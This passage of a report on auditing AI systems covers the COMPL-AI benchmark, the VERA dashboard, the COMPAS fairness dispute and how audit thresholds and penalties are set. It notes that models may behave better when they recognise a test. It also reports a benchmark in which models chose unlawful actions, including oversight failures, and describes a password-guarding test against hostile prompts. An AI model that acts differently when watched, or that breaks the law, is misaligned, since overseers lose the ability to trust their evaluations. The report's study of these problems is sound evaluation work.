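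Two other requirements differ even more from the benchmarks meant to measure them. The Act requires providers to tell deployers what a system can and can't do, but the suite measures how capable the model is. A strong model with no documentation would therefore outscore a weak model whose honest documentation could meet the requirement. The Act also requires that deployers of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, but the suite measures how well a model judges its own accuracy on trivia questions and on guessing film titles from emojis. That information is useful, but it wouldn't help an employer understand why a tool rejected an applicant.

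### The 2024 results

Guldimann and colleagues tested nine open and three closed models, all now old. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 0.82. Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B were last with 0.72. Smaller models tended to be less robust, and every model had trouble with the discrimination tests. Models that scored well on capability did not reliably score well in other areas. For example, Qwen1.5-72B came fifth on capability but last on both discrimination and interpretability.

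The researchers also concluded that no popular model complied with the Act. They based this mainly on how little companies disclosed about their training and data, not on the models' scores. The relevant duties didn't apply yet in 2024.

Missing results make the models harder to compare. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 for robustness and Claude 3 Opus 0.81, but the researchers could run only two of the five robustness tests on Claude. On those two, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.78 and 0.87, and Claude scored 0.78 and 0.85, so nearly all of the gap comes from the three tests that weren't run on Claude. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence under the EU AI* (2026) describes a later dashboard for general-purpose models that shows which results are missing and how the total would change under other aggregation rules. Its developers included these features because aggregate scores "can invite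 overinterpretation".

Some of the high scores also mean little. In the privacy test, the researchers used names and email addresses from a public dataset because they didn't know what most of the models had trained on. A model can't reveal an address it has never seen, so a score of 1.00 may only mean that the model hadn't trained on those addresses. The copyright test has a similar weakness, and Guldimann and colleagues call both tests largely ineffective. Even so, the two tests determine the whole score for privacy and data governance, which counts for a fifth of the total, so every model got almost the full 0.20 points for it.

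### The suite and leaderboard since 2024

INSAIT and LatticeFlow later ran the suite on small models distilled from DeepSeek's, meaning they were trained on a larger model's outputs. LatticeFlow AI reported that they did well on toxic language but had "critical compliance gaps" in cybersecurity and bias. That wording goes further than the 2024 COMPL-AI paper, which said that its scores didn't support conclusions about compliance.

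LatticeFlow's public leaderboard, *compl-ai-board*, added results for Google's Gemini models soon after the launch. As of September 2025, its files had not changed since 2 December 2024. A company that wants a score for a current model may therefore have to run the suite itself.

In March 2026 the suite's developers were partway through revising it, according to the project's software page, *COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI. They had rebuilt it on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. In several tests, models now write out an answer, whereas the old version compared the probabilities of the available options. The developers warn that old and new scores aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. They plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

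The revised list has nine benchmarks for capability and two for discrimination, the same two as in 2024. A new requirement, societal alignment, covers truthfulness and honesty. Training data, copyright, privacy and traceability are no longer on the list. In 2024, the researchers couldn't run the training data test on any model, and the tests for the other three showed almost no difference between models. Removing them is better than giving every model a perfect score for privacy, but it leaves privacy and data governance without a benchmark.

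### VERA, a dashboard for reviewers

In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) try to make such scores easier to use when a company decides whether to deploy a model. Several of them work at the French bank BNP Paribas, where engineers run the tests but managers approve the deployments. At one review, someone asked which tests produced a score of 0.50 for disclosing that a model is an AI. To answer, staff had to search a 209-line log for ten responses.

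VERA presents the results in a web browser. A reviewer selects a model, runs the benchmarks and sees a score for each of COMPL-AI's twelve measurable requirements from 2024. Clicking a score opens the tests behind it and an example of the model's responses. Every exported document identifies the test run it came from, so readers can check the figures.

The dashboard also covers the six requirements without benchmarks. Named reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility, and staff fill in forms for three others, which VERA marks as attestations to distinguish them from measurements. For environmental impact, VERA measures the electricity that the tests use (0.0169 kWh for one model), but not the energy used to train the model.

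The dashboard's main display combines four requirements into a "Trust Factor" from 0 to 100. Quériaux and colleagues ran the dashboard on four small open models.

| | Weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience to cyberattack | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Toxic language | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy | 0.20 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
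| Robustness | 0.20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Trust Factor** | | **66.4** | **58.9** | **66.4** | **67.0** |

All four are in the orange band, between 40 and 70. The researchers describe these limits as policy choices, not as part of the Act.

Two of the rows don't measure any difference between the models. The privacy test scans 230 invented bank documents instead of questioning the model. The normal robustness test couldn't run, and the simpler check that replaced it gave every model a perfect score. Together, the two rows add 34.6 points to each Trust Factor. Because a reviewer once mistook such a score for a normal measurement, VERA marks the replacement in its detailed results, but the warning doesn't appear on the main display.

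The evaluation tested whether people could read the results. Ten participants answered six questions using raw files and then six similar questions using the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 of 60 to 42 of 60, and the typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, although the drop in time wasn't statistically significant. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff the bank built VERA for.

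The dashboard, which groups benchmarks by requirement, made them harder to count. Seven people counted them correctly from the raw files, but only three did so from the dashboard. Missing tests can change a score considerably, as with Claude's robustness, so a reviewer needs to see how many there were.

None of the four test runs contributed to a decision to release a system. VERA also tests the model the bank hosts, not a finished chatbot with its own instructions, documents and filters. VERA makes the evidence easier to read, but the bank would still have to find out how the chatbot treats its customers.

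### From a model's score to one system

A score is weaker evidence if the benchmark has become too easy, if the model was trained on the answers, or if the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

The first problem, called saturation, was already visible in 2024, when all 12 models scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for harmful content. Such a test can still identify an unusually bad model, but it can't distinguish between the others. Saturation is a stated reason for the revision of COMPL-AI, which added harder capability tests, such as one in which models repair real software. The remaining tests for bias, discrimination and toxic language were published between 2020 and 2023.

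The second problem is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions. If it gets 60% of the other 400 right, its score is (100 + 240) ÷ 500, or 68%. A buyer who relied on that score would expect too much of the model on new questions. Contamination is another reason for the revision, but an old public benchmark has had years to spread across the internet.

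The third problem, which the developers don't list among their reasons, is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. Some of the questions are easy to recognise as tests. For example, few customers would write "Can you verify your human status?" A good result on such questions is therefore weaker evidence of ordinary behaviour than the same result in realistic conversations.

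Public benchmarks also leave out some serious risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the risks that the EU wants developers of general-purpose models to assess. It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, and concluded that public benchmarks alone aren't enough to show compliance.

Even a perfect benchmark of the model would leave out the rest of the system, which can also affect compliance. One legal duty is to let people know that they are dealing with an AI. Yi-34B denied being human on only 36% of the test's 74 questions, but a shop that used it might still comply by putting a clear notice above the chat window. Another shop might fail to comply, even with a model that had a perfect score, if it instructed the model to play a human employee.

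A system's security also depends on more than the model's benchmark score. In one of COMPL-AI's tests, a model guards a password against hostile prompts, and Claude 3 Opus resisted 84% of them. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, someone with ten attempts would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.84¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the system blocked users after two attempts, that chance would fall to 29%, though the model's benchmark score would be the same.

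The scores are more useful for ruling models out than for approving them. Mistral-7B resisted only 31% of the same attacks, so a bank would have good reason not to use it for a public chatbot without strong safeguards. A high score should only qualify a model for further testing.

Tests that make a model act in a specific situation better reflect how it behaves in use. *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact* (Nachez) reports on one such benchmark, which the non-profit Aithos published in May 2026. The benchmark tests 12 models in ten scenarios based on the AI Act and EU data protection law, including manipulation, psychological profiling and failures of human oversight. According to IT Brief UK, the best model chose an unlawful action in 46% of cases and the worst in 93%.

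Those figures give strong reason not to assume that a leading model will follow the law without further safeguards. They don't measure how often companies' systems break the law, because Aithos chose the scenarios, and a real system may rarely face them or may have controls that block the unlawful action. An employer would learn more by running its complete hiring system on realistic applications from qualified and unqualified people in each group and counting the wrong rejections.

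## What the cases share, where they differ and why measurement is hard

The table compares the nine cases. The row for the EU AI Act describes the law itself because most online questionnaires based on it classify a system but include no questions about how well it works.

| | Who answers | Evidence | Scale | Aggregation | Threshold | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
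| Aletheia Framework | Project team | Anything from prose to code | None | None | Reviewer's judgement | Whoever signs off the product | No sign-off |
| Microsoft's fairness checklist | Product team | The team's own notes | None | None | Each team sets its own | Nobody, unless the team appoints someone | The team revises the system or considers stopping |
| ALTAI | A team from the organisation | Its own answers | A score for each of seven requirements | Unpublished | None | Nobody | Recommendations |
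| VDE specification | Not specified | Mostly documents | A to G | Rounded averages | None | Not specified | A worse grade |
| AI Verify | The company or an auditor | Documents and software tests | Yes, No or N/A, plus test figures | None | None | An auditor, if the company wants one | A weaker report |
| Canada's assessment | Federal department | Its own answers | Points, then Levels I to IV | Sum, with a possible 15% deduction | Boundaries between levels | Experts the department chooses, from Level II | A high score brings more duties |
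| New York's bias audit law | An auditor the employer hires | Numbers of people selected | Impact ratio | None | None | City department | Fines for a missing audit, none for a low ratio |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Technical documents and test results | Compliant or not | Every requirement must be met | "Appropriate" levels, which the provider interprets | Often the provider, then the authorities | The system may not go on sale |
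| COMPL-AI | The model under test | Its responses | 0 to 1 | Averages | None for the overall score | Anyone who reruns the tests | A lower score |

None of the nine cases combines a measured outcome, a fixed minimum, an outside checker and a penalty for falling below the minimum. New York's law comes closest, but it has no minimum. Canada's assessment has fixed score thresholds, but they sort systems by expected impact, so a high score does not indicate bad conduct.

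The most precise measurements tend to have the mildest consequences. COMPL-AI gives each model a score to two decimal places, but nothing happens to a model that does badly. The EU AI Act can keep a product off the market, but it relies on vague words such as "appropriate". One likely reason is that researchers can publish a debatable formula if nobody has to pass the test, while a legislator who picks a number has to defend it for every system the law covers.

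Two completed forms may not answer the same questions, because several of the instruments let users leave some out. When ALTAI came out, Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that companies had no formal scheme, not even self-certification, to show they followed it.

### One principle, several incompatible measures

To set a minimum for fairness, a legislator would first have to choose a measure, and reasonable measures can conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same for both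 groups, because about the same share of high-risk Black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an equation that holds for any tool that labels people high-risk or low-risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
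- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool labels high-risk.

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people, or one for every four if the PPV is 80%. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p)N who don't reoffend gives the FPR.

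Suppose a tool has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in two groups with different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders (p) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| FNR | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| FPR | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

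The tool treats the groups equally by two measures, but someone in Group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in Group B who won't. Closing that gap would make the groups unequal by one of the other two measures. If the tool wrongly flagged 20% of Group B's non-reoffenders, as it does in Group A, it would flag 160 of them, and only half of the people it flagged in Group B would reoffend. If it instead cut Group A's false positive rate to 5% and kept the PPV at 80%, it could flag only 100 of the 500 reoffenders in Group A. A useful tool can avoid this conflict only if the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly.

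Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS's high-risk labels had been correct equally often for both groups, and it had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in reoffending rates would still have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

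Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values, and that framing it as mathematics made it harder for the people affected to take part. Equal PPV lets a judge read a score the same way for everyone. Equal error rates mean that people who won't reoffend run the same risk of a wrong label in both groups. No statistic can show which of these matters more. Jacobs and Wallach also point out that COMPAS counts new arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that distorts the base rates and every measure calculated from them.

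The harm an error does also depends on what happens to people labelled high-risk. A false positive is a serious harm if it leads to a stricter penalty. But Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to reduce reoffending, so a high score can bring a benefit such as extra support. In that case, people the tool wrongly labels low-risk lose out.

The equation doesn't make every gap unavoidable. In the AI Verify example, half of the men and half of the women were qualified, so the hiring tool could in principle have had equal error rates and an equal PPV. But COMPL-AI's income test averages two measures that conflict when base rates differ. Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the test earn more than the threshold. A model that classifies everyone correctly has a demographic parity distance of 0.20 and an equalized odds distance of 0, so it scores 0.90, while a model that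 puts everyone in the lower income group scores 1.00.

### Validity and substitutes for a principle

Nobody can observe fairness directly, so a measure has to use something observable in its place. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms from software result from a poor match between the two. One of their examples is software that the US healthcare system uses to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Many of these programs predict a patient's future costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But Black patients often had less access to care and therefore cost less than white patients with similar needs, so even a perfect prediction of costs would have selected the wrong people. In one such program, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

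Most checkpoints make a similar substitution, such as a datasheet for transparency or a named business owner for accountability. These choices may be sensible, but somebody has to test whether they work.

The test has to check for two kinds of error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge other models' answers, associates reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. Averaging 100 measurements of a person's height with a good tape measure largely cancels out the random errors. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, so even the average of a million profiles would be too high. Companies that assess themselves may also err mostly in their own favour, and collecting more self-assessments wouldn't correct that.

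Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. The last column of the table applies them to the nine cases.

| Aspect | Question | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the result look plausible? | Because VDE averages its grades, a loan system can get a B for transparency without explaining anything to applicants |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole quality and nothing else? | New York's ratio ignores which applicants were qualified |
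| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same quality? | The AI Verify hiring tool has a gap of 15 points on one error rate and none on another |
| Discriminant validity | Does it accidentally measure something else? | COMPL-AI turns a duty to disclose a model's limits into a test of its ability |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that didn't go into it? | Canada's published reviews include no test of whether high scores predict harm |
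| Hypothesis validity | Do the results support well-founded expectations? | COMPL-AI's income score can fall when a model becomes more accurate for both sexes |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | The AgeX team decided from its ALTAI scores that five requirements needed no changes |

They describe validity as a matter of degree, "not a yes/no box to be checked". A measure can be good enough to decide what to investigate but too weak to decide what to ban.

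Jacobs and Wallach's framework is harder to apply to ethics than to height. Convergent validity requires comparison with an established measure, and there is no measure of fairness that everyone accepts. Their solution is to require people to state which understanding of fairness a measure is meant to capture, so that others can at least test it against that understanding. They also leave out agreement between assessors, which matters less for mathematical models but a great deal for checklists, as the conflicting ALTAI charts for one recommender showed.

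### What researchers have measured

Researchers have proposed many measures, but most concern a few principles and a few parts of a system. In an October 2025 review, Rismani and colleagues screened 1,618 papers by title and abstract and kept the 257 that proposed a way to assess one of eleven ethics principles. The table shows where the 791 measures in those papers are concentrated, with some measures counted under more than one principle.

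| Principle | Measures | Part of the system most often assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | Model or output (321) |
| Transparency | 167 | Model or output (113) |
| Privacy | 112 | Data (71) |
| Trust | 84 | How users interact with the output (81) |
| The other seven together | 79 | How users interact with the output (49) |

Across all principles, 57.3% of the measures assessed the model and 42.6% assessed its output. Only 25.4% assessed how people interact with the output, and 16.2% assessed the data. Measures of a whole system were rare except for sustainability, where 15 of 17 measures covered things like total energy use.

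The emphasis on models matters because harm can arise between the parts of a system. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and recruiters then interview 45 of the recommended men but only 30 of the women. A fairness test of the model would find an impact ratio of 1.00 and miss the disparity in the whole process, where the ratio is 0.67.

The collection also left out some kinds of harm. Rismani and colleagues linked 205 measures to harm to society, but these all concerned loss of information or damage to the environment, not political, cultural or socio-economic harm. A company that wanted to answer ALTAI's questions about jobs and democracy with a measurement would therefore have found little help in the collection.

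Another 137 measures relied on users' own reports, such as how much control they felt they had. These reports can reveal problems that a technical test misses, but users may feel more in control than they are. A persuasive system could score well while influencing people more than they realise.

The review covers computing research, not the measures companies use internally. Its database search ended in August 2023, so it also misses most of the newer tests for language models. The balance may have changed since then, although COMPL-AI's move towards more capability tests doesn't suggest much change.

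### Who sets the threshold

Even a valid measure can't show what level is good enough. Research can estimate how many people a tool harms at each setting, but deciding whether that number is acceptable means weighing one harm against another.

Suppose officials must choose how likely someone has to be to reoffend before a tool flags them. If missing a reoffender is c times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the tool should flag everyone whose probability of reoffending is above 1/(1 + c). Chouldechova cites estimates of c from 2.6 to more than 15. The threshold is about 28% if c is 2.6 and about 6% if c is 15. A statistician can calculate the threshold, but c depends on how bad people think it is to punish someone more harshly for a crime they would never have committed.

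Drink-driving laws involve the same kind of choice. Scientists can estimate how crash risk rises with a driver's blood alcohol level, but countries set different limits. They have to choose some limit, because a rule against "inappropriate" drinking would leave drivers and police to argue over every case.

Raji and colleagues cite an aerospace standard that allows critical systems a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour of use. Engineers can work towards that number because there is little dispute about what counts as a critical failure. But people disagree about how to measure fairness as well as what level to require, so a body with the authority to settle disagreements, such as a legislature, regulator or court, has to decide. If none does, a provider or standards committee decides instead, often without hearing from the people affected.

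A legislature could set one minimum threshold for hiring tools and another for medical software. A weaker option is to require each company to publish its own threshold before testing, so that applicants could challenge a lenient one.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to one version of a system, with particular users in a particular setting. A change in any of these can make the result out of date.

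The risk tool shows how this can happen without any change to the software. In Group A's town, half of the people reoffend, and 80% of those the tool flags reoffend. If a second town with a base rate of 20% adopts the tool and the error rates stay the same, only 50% of the people flagged there will reoffend. A judge who relied on the first town's audit would treat many people as more dangerous than they are.

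Users change too. If an inspector comes to rely too much on the borescope tool, the two together will miss more damage, even though the model is as accurate as before.

One ALTAI question is whether the team has a way to decide when a changed system needs a new review of its robustness and safety. That covers software updates but could miss the second town and the inattentive inspector. New York requires a new audit every year, which is easy to enforce, but a company could update its tool the day after an audit and use the old result for almost 12 months.

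American medical device makers work under stricter rules, according to Raji and colleagues. They must keep updating their risk assessments as they discover new risks, and they monitor products after sale. The controls a device needs also depend on its intended use, because the same algorithm may pose very different risks when it identifies tumours than when it identifies cats. An AI audit could borrow from this by listing the events that would make it invalid, such as a new model version, a new group of users or a large change in the base rate. Research on ethics measures offers little support for this so far. Rismani and colleagues found only a few papers that discussed how a measure could support long-term monitoring, all of which tracked energy use or emissions.

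### How targets change behaviour

People behave differently once money or jobs depend on a measurement. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Jacobs and Wallach describe how American school districts judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, sometimes to decide who kept their job. Schools manipulated the scores, and teachers concentrated on what was in the tests. The teachers' ratings were also unreliable. One respected New York teacher got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

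Companies can game AI ethics requirements in similar ways without lying. They can choose the fairness metric with the smallest gap, train a model on a public benchmark or write datasheets that only an assessor will read. New York employers can give a hiring tool slightly less weight so that it no longer needs an audit.

Three remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it can miss |
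|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | Answering "yes" without doing the work | Documents written only for the assessor |
| Outside audit | Judging one's own work generously | An auditor's wish to be hired again |
| Random checks | Preparing only the systems or answers that inspectors will see | Problems that the check doesn't look for |

For outside audits, the method matters as well as the auditor's independence. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys of tax audits, which found that a fixed, vetted method was one of the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results and pay their taxes in full.

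Random checks can work even if inspectors examine few systems, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false answer saves a company €100,000, and inspectors check 5% of systems and catch every false answer in those they check. A company that cares only about money will answer honestly if the fine is above €2 million (100,000 ÷ 0.05). If inspectors miss half of the false answers, the fine must be above €4 million. With a 5% chance of detection, New York's maximum of $547,500 a year for a continuing violation is an expected cost of about $27,000. Inspectors can also randomise the test by drawing new questions after a company submits its model, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

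These remedies make answers more honest but can't make a poor measure valid. An independent auditor with a random sample could confirm that an employer selects equal shares of men and women, even if its tool rejects the best-qualified women and accepts less qualified ones. Higher stakes can also discourage honesty where no one can check the answer. Musiio's founders admitted that no security expert had reviewed their system. If that answer could have led to a large fine, they would have had a reason to write something vaguer.

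### Three views of what checkpoints are for

The people who design checkpoints disagree about their purpose, which explains many of the differences between the nine cases. Madaio and colleagues think the most useful result of an ethics checklist may be a discussion that wouldn't otherwise happen. The best argument for this view is that nobody can list every risk in advance. A fixed question covers a problem someone has already thought of, while a designer, a lawyer and a recruiter talking together may notice a new one.

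A rejected job applicant, however, didn't take part in the discussion and can't tell whether it was any good. That is the best reason for supplying verifiable criteria, as the VDE specification tries to do. Hauschke and Hildebrandt adopt a model meant to clarify what a value means, explain how to check whether a system fulfils it, and deal openly with conflicts between values. Each step still involves value judgements, but public criteria let other people find and criticise those judgements, as with VDE's averaging rule.

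Raji and colleagues put more weight on a sound process. They draw on procedural justice, the idea that people have reason to accept a result if it came from a fair and thorough procedure. This view is strongest where harm is rare or takes a long time to appear. Commercial airlines have about one accident for every two million flights, so an airline has to check its maintenance directly instead of waiting for crashes to reveal problems. An employer with 17 applicants from a small ethnic group also can't learn much from their selection rate, but an auditor can examine how the employer built and tested its tool. Records of the process also help investigators find the cause if something goes wrong.

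Raji and colleagues acknowledge that a good process doesn't guarantee a good product. A power plant can produce electricity reliably and still pollute, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened in an industry with some of the strictest procedures.

Each view can explain why a company that completed its checklist still has an unfair product. Perhaps the team never had a serious discussion, the criteria were too vague, or the process was careless. The nine cases don't provide the evidence needed to choose between these explanations.

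| Purpose | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting deliberation | Teams that discuss the questions find more problems and change more designs than people who complete the same form alone | The two groups do equally well |
| Supplying verifiable criteria | Independent assessors give the same grades, and systems with better grades cause less harm | Assessors agree, but the grades don't predict harm |
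| Proving a sound process | Organisations with better processes cause less harm, including kinds that no criterion covers | Harm is just as common in organisations with good processes |

One trial could compare all three. Researchers might recruit 120 companies with similar hiring tools and randomly assign 30 to hold guided discussions, 30 to meet a set of minimum grades and 30 to undergo an audit of their development process. The last 30 would carry on as before, so the researchers could tell whether any of the methods helped. A year later, outside testers who didn't know which company had used which method would send the same realistic applications through each company's complete hiring process and count how many qualified applicants from each demographic group were rejected.

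The researchers would have to announce beforehand which error rates they would compare, since different measures could favour different methods. They would also need to look for harms that weren't on anyone's list, such as a tool rejecting people who took time off work because of illness. Otherwise, the trial would not measure the main benefit that supporters of deliberation expect.
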